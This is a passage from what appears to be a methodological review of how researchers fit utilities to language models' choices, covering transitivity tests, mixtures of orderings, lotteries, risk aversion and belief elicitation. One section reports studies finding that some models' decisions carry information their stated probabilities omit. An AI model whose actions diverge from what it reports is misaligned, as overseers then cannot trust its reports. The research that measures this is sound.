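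High accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence of a consistent ranking. If the answers had no common order, utilities fitted to some pairs could not predict the others. But the two outcomes in a random held-out pair are usually far apart in the ranking. A fit of 100 outcomes that is always right about outcomes at least ten places apart, and no better than a coin toss for closer ones, would still be 91 per cent accurate.

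Accuracy depends only on the ranking of the utilities, so it cannot show whether they form an interval scale. If a model had a fixed ranking and was sampled at a temperature near zero, any utilities in the right order would predict its choices with 100 per cent accuracy, although those choices would contain no information about how far apart the utilities are.

At higher temperatures, the choice probabilities do carry such information, but it depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose a model picks a over b 99.9 per cent of the time and b over c 75 per cent of the time. With normal noise of equal variance, the utility difference between a and b is 4.6 times as large as that between b and c. With the logistic noise that sampling produces, it is 6.3 times as large. The problem is worst for choices that never vary, which made up almost three quarters of the pairs in Autenrieth's data.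 An outcome that loses every comparison has no best-fitting utility, because a lower value always fits slightly better.

A stricter test would use the fitted utilities to predict the probabilities themselves. Under Luce's rule, for example, P(a,b) and P(b,c) together determine P(a,c). If a fit passed many such tests, its utility differences would at least be consistent with one another. Buchanan and Foster give a reason to expect fits to fail. When they asked twelve models to choose between investments, the ranking of the options stayed fairly stable but the strength of preference did not. Adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Even if the probabilities did fit, the spacing of the utilities would still come only from how consistently a model chooses. Gambles offer a separate way to measure that spacing, and Mazeika and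 colleagues also asked their models about lotteries.

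## Testing whether one noisy ordering explains a language model's choices

The fits described so far assume that a language model has one utility for each outcome and that random noise explains every departure from the resulting ranking. The usual evidence for this assumption is predictive accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 per cent of its held-out preferences, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered A or B at random. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the average for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, was 94.4 per cent. But random answering is a weak baseline, and the fits could be this accurate even if a model had several similar rankings, or a ranking that depended on how the experimenter asked the question.

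### Repeating, reversing and rewording a question

Repeating a prompt is the least demanding check. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the most probable outcomes stabilised quickly under repeated sampling. This is expected because repeating a prompt only improves the estimate of fixed probabilities. Repetition is even less informative at a temperature of zero. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which asks models to choose between films, presents the same pair ten times at this setting and requires 95 per cent agreement, which a model could achieve by always answering "A".

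Reversing the options exposes that habit. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four possible answers each. They listed the answers in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. Each change significantly altered the models' answers, often by more than the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Neighbouring answers are a third of the scale apart, so a model exceeds 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions.

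*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, also reversed the order of the answers and found smaller effects. It tested newer models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. The models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed questions and 0.73 for open-ended ones. The mean change across models was about 0.03, upwards for closed questions and downwards for open-ended ones. The models therefore mostly kept their positions relative to one another, but each model may still have changed its answers to individual questions, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average.

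Rewording can change the answers much more. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than GPT-4o did. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and four wordings of each dilemma. Once the prompt no longer resembled the famous version of the trolley problem, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer (sacrificing one person to save several) 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as the reasoning models did. The original difference may therefore have come more from the familiar wording than from the models' values.

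The critic who reworded Mazeika and colleagues' questions about saving lives found a similar sensitivity. When he stated who would die under each option, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4, but the ranking of the groups stayed the same. The paper's first author said his team had found the utilities quite stable under other rewordings. Both findings could be right, since some rewordings also change how the model interprets the question.

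The same difficulty affects part of Khan and colleagues' evidence. They had GPT-4o write versions of job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, then asked the five models to rate them. Asking for reasons significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager also significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions, though not the same three. However, a model may judge better after giving reasons, and an applicant and a manager may want different things from a letter. Reversing a list of answers is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the meaning of the question.

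Huang and Diggans found that the choice of model affected the answers more than the wording did. Wording could still have had a large effect, because the models they compared disagreed substantially with one another.

### Allowing "no preference"

Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives from different countries. For every pair of 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to choose between saving one person in each. They presented each pair in both orders and did this three times. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries, as in the original study. On a five-point scale that added "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They concluded that its apparent preferences depended largely on how the question was asked.

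One possible reply, which the original study's first author made to a similar objection, is that an indifferent model's forced answers should average about 50 per cent over both orders, which would not produce a ranking of countries. The ranking therefore suggests that nationality has some effect on the forced answers, even if slight. GPT-4o's training may also encourage it to answer "no preference" to questions about nationality, whatever it would choose if it had to.

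An experimenter could test this by adding lives to one side, just as adding a cent to one option tests whether a person is indifferent. If GPT-4o stops choosing the middle answer, "no preference", once the choice is between two lives in one country and one in another, its exchange rates between countries must be below two. If it still answers "no preference" between one life and ten, the middle answer does not measure indifference. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, so their result fits either possibility.

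Researchers who allow neutral answers must also decide how to analyse them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" in moral dilemmas. It reports how often they do so, but excludes these answers when ranking the models' values. Suppose a model answers "equal" 90 times in 100, chooses one action eight times and chooses the other twice. If the neutral answers are excluded, the model seems to prefer the first action, because it chose that action in 80 per cent of the remaining answers.

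### Measuring violations of strong transitivity

Even if wording and order had no effect, a model's choices might not fit one ranking. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used models to judge answers to questions and counted how often their preferences formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. We can't tell from these rates alone whether one noisy ordering explains the choices, because a chooser who follows Luce's rule with moderate utility differences and answers each question once can produce cycles 13 per cent of the time, as the earlier example of a student showed.

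Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, therefore estimated choice probabilities from repeated answers. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the pedestrian whom a runaway car should hit, the city with the larger population, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which gave 1,225 pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings (two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian"). They sampled each version several times and labelled the items with random letters.

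Their test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For three items ranked a, b, c,

shortfall = the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c), minus P(a,c),

counted as zero if the result is negative. If a model picks a over b 80 per cent of the time, b over c 70 per cent and a over c 65 per cent, the shortfall is 0.15. Chawla and colleagues average this over all 19,600 triples in a task.

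Some shortfall would appear by chance even if the true probabilities obeyed the condition. With 40 answers per pair and a true probability of 0.7, for instance, the observed frequency has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues estimate how much shortfall chance would produce as follows.

1. They give each item a score, its average share of wins against all other items, and rank the items by this score.
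2. They fit a curve that predicts the choice probability for any pair from the difference in their scores. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls and gives ½ for equal scores.
3. They simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with the same number of answers for each pair as in the real data.
4. They compute the average shortfall in each simulated set and see how many reach the observed one.

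For nearly every model and task, the observed shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations. To check whether combining different prompts caused this gap, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess over the simulated average remained significant every time, but its size varied greatly. The median excess across the eight was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians and only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities. Even an excess that small can be significant, because with enough samples the test detects negligible departures from a single curve.

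### What a rejection rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain such choices, whatever the noise. They argue that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition of these models, in which each item has a fixed score and the noise has the same distribution for every item. The probability of choosing one item over another then depends only on the difference between their scores and cannot fall as that difference grows.

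But they count Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian fit among these models, and its separate variances allow violations. For instance, if outcomes a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, then P(a,b) is 0.63, P(b,c) is almost 1 and P(a,c) is 0.75. The shortfall is 0.25, although the outcomes have a single ranking by mean utility. It arises because the utility of a varies so widely that it sometimes falls below those of b and c, which hardly vary. A significant shortfall therefore does not refute this kind of fit.

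Similarity between items has a related effect. In Savage's example, a boy always takes the better of two bicycles but wavers between either bicycle and a pony. The 50 pedestrians in Chawla and colleagues' task differ in who they are and in whether they cross with the signal. A model might reliably choose to hit whichever of two otherwise identical people is crossing illegally, but choose inconsistently between either of them and a very different person. This breaks strong transitivity but not necessarily weak transitivity. The noise for similar items is correlated, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

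Violations of weak stochastic transitivity are harder to reconcile with a single noisy ordering. With normal noise, the item with the higher mean wins at least half the time, whatever the variances and correlations, so majority choices cannot form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

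Noise with an unusual distribution could still produce a cycle of weak preferences. Butler and Pogrebna's three lotteries form a cycle in which each will probably pay more than the next, although all three pay $5 on average. If a model valued items by drawing independently from distributions like these, it would choose each item over the next in the cycle 5/9 of the time. However, independent draws cannot make all three probabilities in a cycle exceed about 0.62, so a cycle of strong preferences would rule out this explanation too.

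One example among 19,600 triples does not show how common such cycles are. The average shortfall combines cycles with cases in which P(a,c) is above one half but still too low, and the table of results for separate wordings and orders does not report weak transitivity. A direct check would count the cycles and compare that count with the number produced by simulations of a fitted single ordering. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* plans such a comparison for its film choices, using answers simulated from Luce's rule. The simulations needed here would also have to include unequal variances.

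Exactly tied pairs complicate a formal test. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the theory behind existing tests assumes that no choice probability equals one half. A model that always picks the first option presented will produce such ties whenever the experimenter averages over both presentation orders.

The random letters may also create violations. According to the published procedure, the program draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all wordings and both orders. If a model tends to choose the letter K over T, the item labelled K has an advantage in every version of the question, and separating the results by wording or order does not remove it. Suppose Luce's rule gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881 for three pairs. A letter bias that adds 1 to the log-odds for the first pair and subtracts 1 for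 the last changes these to 0.881, 0.731 and 0.731. The last probability is now 0.15 below the first, a violation, even though the model has one ordering and all its items have the same noise. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated for fixed letters, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every sample would average out the effect.

### A mixture of orderings

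Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several transitive orderings and uses one of them for each choice. The example of the academic with three rankings shows how this can produce a cycle. They suggest that models acquire such orderings because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. They claim only that the models choose as if they had several orderings, not that they have found the mechanism inside the models.

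In their mixture model, the chooser draws ordering k with probability w_k. It then trembles with probability t_k and otherwise follows Luce's rule with that ordering's utilities:

P(a,b) = the sum over k of w_k × [t_k/2 + (1 − t_k) × L_k(a,b)],

where L_k(a,b) is the probability from Luce's rule. For example, suppose a model uses one ordering 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. The first makes a better than b by 2 units, and the second makes b better by 2. With a tremble of 0.2 in both, the model picks a with probability 0.7 × 0.805 + 0.3 × 0.195 = 0.62. A single ordering in which a is better by half a unit predicts the same figure, so only the pattern across many pairs can reveal the mixture.

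Some models write that they cannot choose between two people and are picking at random, and the tremble allows for this. But it also counts order effects as random answering, because always picking the first option looks the same as picking at random once the results from both orders of the options are combined.

The fit allows up to five orderings, which Chawla and colleagues call components. They summarise the weights by the effective number of components, exp(−Σ w_k ln w_k). Two components with equal weights give an effective number of 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The table lists the estimates, with an asterisk where the fit did not converge well.

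| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

For comparison, Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers about the pedestrians from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, and obtained 2.57. The largest human component, with a weight of 59 per cent, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, gives priority to doctors, executives and people who cross legally. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68, while Gemma 3 12B's two components resemble neither. The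 human components can represent different groups of people, but nothing comparable confirms the components found in a language model, and the paper names this lack of independent validation as a limitation.

The components can also be used to compare models. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings of the pedestrians, but some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but share some components. If these components are real, two models with similar overall rankings could still give individual users quite different answers.

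### Predicting new pairs

More components always allow a closer fit, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the choice frequencies in the fifth. The mixture usually predicted these frequencies as well as or better than Luce's rule with a single ordering, with or without trembles. The gains were largest for half-lives and pedestrians, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

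This is better evidence than the transitivity test. Random letters cannot explain the gains, because the letters on one pair carry no information about those on another, but two other explanations remain.

First, the mixture may come from differences in wording, because Chawla and colleagues fitted it to the answers from all four wordings together. If a model ranks jokes one way when it plays a professional comedian and another way when it does not, the combined answers are a mixture of two orderings, but the prompt determines which one the model uses. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording would show whether the components remain.

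The other possibility is a single ordering with unequal variances, which Chawla and colleagues did not include in the comparison. It would add only one number per item, whereas each extra component adds a new set of utilities. It might explain their clearest example of a factual error. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components, which have weights of 29 and 12 per cent, and 41st in the component with the largest weight. A Thurstonian fit could instead give Denver one middling mean with a large variance. Comparisons with cities ranked between third and 41st could distinguish the two explanations. If Denver is either third or 41st, it should beat a city ranked 10th about as often as one ranked 35th, but if its utility varies normally around a middling value, it should beat the one ranked 35th much more often.

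### Violations where there is a right answer

City populations and half-lives have a true order, and a model that had learned it should not violate transitivity. But a model may be uncertain about the order, and more uncertain about some cities than others. Chawla and colleagues interpret the components on factual tasks as persistent confusion about particular items, and those on choices between pedestrians as different systems of values. The fit itself does not support this distinction. If confusion about Denver can produce several components, confusion about how to compare an athlete with an old woman might also produce them.

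The reported violation rates for the cities are also difficult to reconcile. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the main text gives an average of 5.7 per cent of triples, with 13.8 per cent for those that include Denver, but the appendix gives an overall rate of 42 per cent. The main text and the appendix may define a violation differently. For example, one may ignore small shortfalls.

If several orderings caused the violations, models with larger violations should generally need more components. For half-lives, they did not. The table shows the median excess shortfall and the number of components for six models.

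| Model | Excess shortfall | Components |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.055 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.019 | 1.99 |

OLMo 3 7B has the largest violations but only one component, so its answers depart from a single ordering in ways that additional orderings do not help describe. Effects specific to individual pairs, such as those of the random letters, would produce this result because they cause violations without forming a pattern across pairs. The comparison is rough because the violations come from each wording and order separately, while the components come from the combined data.

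Conversely, having more components does not guarantee better predictions. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on cities and jokes to the models having close to one component there. This is true of some models, but OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 components on the cities and Gemma 4 31B has 3.12 on the jokes.

The highest estimates are the least certain. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the method could recover the components of simulated choosers that had one, two, three or five of them. In two examples that they report in detail, with one and five components, it recovered the largest component well. With five, its estimates for the smaller components were less accurate, and it consistently underestimated the trembles. Across all the simulations, it failed when trembles dominated the answers, regardless of the number of components, and when there were many components with similar utilities.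 The fit allows at most five components, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of 4.89 for the pedestrians is almost at the limit. The true number could be higher, or the model's answers might not come from a mixture at all. The reported interval of 4.86 to 4.91 assumes that the mixture model is correct. A more informative simulation would use choosers with one ordering and unequal variances, and check how many components the method estimates.

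Even a perfect fit would not show that a model keeps to one ordering for any length of time. Each answer came from a separate prompt, so the data contain only the choice frequencies for each pair. Birnbaum's example of two people with identical frequencies showed that frequencies alone cannot reveal which answers came from the same ordering. An experimenter could test this by asking several questions in one conversation and repeating this many times, as in Birnbaum's blocks. But the model could then read its earlier answers, and might be consistent only because it was continuing the pattern.

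## Gambles and behaviour as tests of a language model's utilities

Fitted utilities can predict almost every choice between sure outcomes and still fail to predict choices between gambles, because accuracy on sure outcomes depends only on how the utilities rank them. Utilities on an interval scale have to predict both. Davidson and Marschak derived a test of this kind in 1958 but could not carry it out with money.

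### Lotteries with stated and unstated probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues came close to such a test by asking their models about lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Some lotteries had stated probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0. In others, which they call implicit lotteries, the model had to judge the probabilities itself. One example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which would be true if any of several candidates won.

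They estimated each lottery's utility U(L) from the model's forced choices, using the same Thurstonian method as before. They then compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. For example, if $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 a utility of −1, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of −0.2. If the estimate from the model's choices is 0, the error is 0.2.

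The average size of this error fell as models became more capable, for both kinds of lottery. Mazeika and colleagues plot each model's error against its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and report a correlation of −0.68 for the implicit lotteries. MMLU scores therefore account for slightly less than half of the variation in error.

This is better evidence for an interval scale than accuracy on held-out pairs, but a small average error can be easy to achieve. If two outcomes have utilities of 0.5 and 0.7, an even-chance lottery between them should have a utility of 0.6. Any model that places the lottery between its two outcomes will be within 0.1 of that, however it treats probability. The errors would be more informative if compared with those of a deliberately wrong rule, such as one that gives the better outcome a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

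The trend with capability also has a simpler explanation. Less capable models answer less consistently, which makes their utilities harder to estimate, so their error would be larger even if every model maximised expected utility. Averaging the absolute errors hides their direction. A model that undervalues every lottery by 0.1, and so is risk-averse, has the same average error as one that is off by 0.1 in either direction and may only be noisy.

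The implicit lotteries raise Ramsey's problem again. Suppose the party has two possible winners, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model's choices give the party's victory a utility of 0.6. That utility fits expected utility if the first candidate has a two-thirds probability of being the winner, given that the party wins. If the model states a probability of one half instead, the expected utility is 0.5. The difference of 0.1 could mean that the model does not maximise expected utility, or that its choices reflect a different probability from the one it states.

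Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. If the final states have utilities of 1 and 0, and the starting states have a 70 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of leading to the better one, the starting states should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely, the fit became much worse. A good fit is therefore not automatic, but a model that rated hard work highly for its own sake could produce the same contrast.

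### Estimating attitudes to risk

Economists have estimated language models' risk preferences since at least 2024. In the most detailed recent study, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They assumed that an investment's value is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The error model is logistic, so the log-odds of choosing one investment over another are κ times the difference in V. They removed position effects by averaging the log-odds over both orders, or, for models that reveal only their answers, by including both orders in the fit.

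All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. The next table applies four of these estimates to a choice between a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 15 and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 35.

| Model | β | κ | Implied rate of taking the riskier investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.249 | 33% |
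| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.039 | 46% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 34% |

Llama is slightly more risk-averse than Gemma 2 but takes the riskier investment more often, because its choices are much noisier. A researcher who compared only how often each model took the riskier investment would mistake noise for a preference for risk. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by estimating β and κ separately across hundreds of pairs. They also chose a formula in which V changes in proportion to β, so it cannot predict more risk-taking from a more risk-averse chooser with the same κ.

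The formula is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. This utility falls once x exceeds 1/(2β), which is 44 per cent for Ministral, so its fitted utility is lower for a return of 60 per cent than for one of 40 per cent. If returns were normally distributed, an investment with a mean return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 55 per cent would have a more than one-in-four chance of returning over 44 per cent. The estimates are therefore best read as describing how the models trade return against standard deviation. A model can make that trade without considering the probability of any particular outcome, so the experiment does not test whether it maximises expected utility.

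Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if β were 0.0001 or 0.0045, and its choices matched the targets closely. This suggests that the method can recover a utility function of the assumed form, but it does not show that a model without this training has one.

### Inferring beliefs from bets

Measuring utility with lotteries that have stated probabilities requires assuming that the model accepts those probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead specify the payoffs to measure belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

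For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one asked for an ordinary decision, and the other twelve described four decision thresholds in three ways each. For the 20 per cent threshold, the model had to act in one version if the probability was above 20 per cent. In another, missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. A chooser who values every point equally should act when the probability is above 20 per cent in all three versions.

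Smolin and Wilder assume that a single degree of belief z lies behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no question, they fit

log-odds of acting = c + d × log-odds of z.

The model acts half the time when z is at a threshold where its log-odds equal −c/d, and a larger d means less noise. With c = 1.39 and d = 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the model acts 63 per cent of the time when z is 0.3. Multiplying c and d by four leaves the threshold at 0.2 but raises the 63 per cent to 90 per cent. The model's numerical probability reports fix the scale of z, because the fit assumes that they equal z on average.

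For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Allowing two hidden quantities instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

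Weaker models' thresholds for acting depended on how the choice was described, and were often higher for the bet. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.3 for the bet but 0.2 in the other two versions. If it maximises expected utility, then 0.3 times the utility of gaining four points equals 0.7 times the disutility of losing one, so it values the gain at only 2.3 times the loss. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain such a shift. Alternatively, the model might treat the word "bet" as a reason for caution, whatever the payoffs. Errors in the stated probabilities cannot explain the shift, because they would move the thresholds for all three versions together. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot.

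Two of the three versions tell the model how to decide, so they measure how well it applies an instruction to its belief and don't measure its own utilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test stated beliefs without assuming any utilities. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Their error model includes logistic noise and every other random-utility model, provided that the utilities depend only on the action and the true diagnosis.

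If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decisions, the decisions should contain no information about who is ill beyond that probability. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill and decides to treat half of them. If 40 per cent of the treated patients turn out to be ill and only 20 per cent of the others, the model's decisions reflect something that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models.

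Part of the discrepancy could come from sampling. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model reasons separately about the probability and the decision, each answer may contain information that the other lacks, even if every decision follows the belief the model has reached at that point. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging five stated probabilities for each case.

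That study then presents the same threshold in several forms, including a bet, an insurance policy, a contract and a choice against a sure amount. In the last form, a threshold of 25 per cent becomes a choice between 100 for certain and 400 if the event happens. A model that values every unit equally should give consistent answers across the forms. But if its utility is the square root of the amount, it should give up the sure 100 only when it assigns the event a probability of at least 50 per cent, because the square root of 400 is only twice that of 100. Different answers could therefore come from curved utility instead of incoherence.

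### What a finite procedure would require

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that ran Ramsey's procedure, or Davidson and Suppes's, on a language model. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites two 2026 papers that may come close: Andrews's *Revealed rationality*, which uses representation theorems, and Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch books for language models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Finding one would show that a model's betting odds are inconsistent, but would not measure its utilities.

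The following sketch uses invented numbers to show what the full procedure might involve. The outcomes are numbers of people saved from an illness. The event is the roll of a die with ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, as in the Stanford experiments.

The experimenter would first check that the model treats ZOJ as an even-chance event. One gamble saves 20 people on ZOJ and 10 on ZEJ, and the other swaps the two numbers. The model should favour neither gamble when the log-odds are averaged over both orders of presentation. A model that always answers "A" would also pass this test, so the experimenter would then raise the 20 to 21 in one of the gambles. The model should now choose that gamble, whether the 21 is saved on ZOJ or ZEJ and whether the gamble is labelled "A" or "B".

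The experimenter next finds outcomes that are equally spaced in utility, using Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff questions, which avoid sure options. The first step is to find the x that makes "x on ZOJ, 2 on ZEJ" as good as "10 on ZOJ, 4 on ZEJ". If x is 20, 20 replaces 10 in the next question. A model with logarithmic utility would give the series 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

The procedure would produce a series from almost any answers, so it needs checks that could fail. If the six numbers are equally spaced and the model maximises expected utility, it should be indifferent between the two gambles in each row.

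| Wider gamble, with even chances | Narrower gamble, with even chances |
|---|---|
| 10 or 80 people | 20 or 40 people |
| 10 or 320 people | 40 or 80 people |
| 20 or 320 people | 40 or 160 people |

If a model gave the better outcome of an even-chance gamble a weight below one half, its series would still be equally spaced in utility, though the steps would be larger. But if the table used the model's own six numbers, the model would choose the narrower gamble in every row.

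The experimenter would measure the probability of another event, such as rain in Paris tomorrow, only after these checks. Suppose the model is indifferent between saving 320 people if it rains and 10 if it does not, and saving 80 if it rains and 20 if it does not. The first option is better by two steps if it rains and worse by one step if it does not, so the model's probability of rain is 1/3. The model should then also be indifferent between saving 160 if it rains and 40 if it does not, and saving 40 if it rains and 80 if it does not, because these options differ by the same numbers of steps. If it is, the experimenter can compare 1/3 with the probability that the model states when asked.

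The experimenter would have to repeat all this in other wordings, since a spacing that changed with the wording would not be a stable property of the model. A model could pass every check by calculating the expected number of people saved, which would give the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. Passing would therefore show that the model applies a consistent rule to questions about gambles, but not whether the same utilities affect anything else it does.

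### Do preferred outcomes improve a model's work?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the utilities apply beyond the two-letter format, but naming a painting is still a hypothetical choice that has no consequences for the model.

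*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, animals saved and political policies). All 28 fits predicted held-out choices with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was selected as the best.

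The researchers compared pairs of texts that a language model wrote for the same task. The prompt for one text promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the prompt for the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promises. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties.

The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the tasks and judges could detect differences in quality. The table shows how often text from the left-hand prompt won, excluding ties.

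| Prompt | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, against low-utility outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort, against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

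The high-utility outcome produced no significant advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to make an effort produced a significant advantage in 25. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The judges may have missed small improvements, since they declared more than half the pairs tied. But the 95 per cent interval for the average win rate runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any advantage above 50 per cent is probably less than a seventh of the advantage from asking for effort. The researchers also found no benefit on tasks with objective scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent with a high-utility promise, 59.5 per cent with a low-utility one and 57.3 per cent with none. The researchers could measure how small an effect the judges can detect by giving them texts with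 a known number of small improvements.

The models also had room to improve, because they wrote better when told to try harder. However, the instruction may have changed what they understood the task to be. It made incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model trained to do every task as well as the user seems to want might try harder when asked but not when offered a reward, even if it had real preferences about the reward. A better test would let the model decide how much work to do, for instance by offering the preferred outcome for a long task and a less preferred one for a short task. The experimenter would also have to swap the rewards, in case the model favours long tasks.

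The researchers conclude that the fitted preferences do not act as incentives. In expected-utility terms, however, the value of extra effort is

increase in the chance of winning × probability that the sponsor pays × utility gained if it does.

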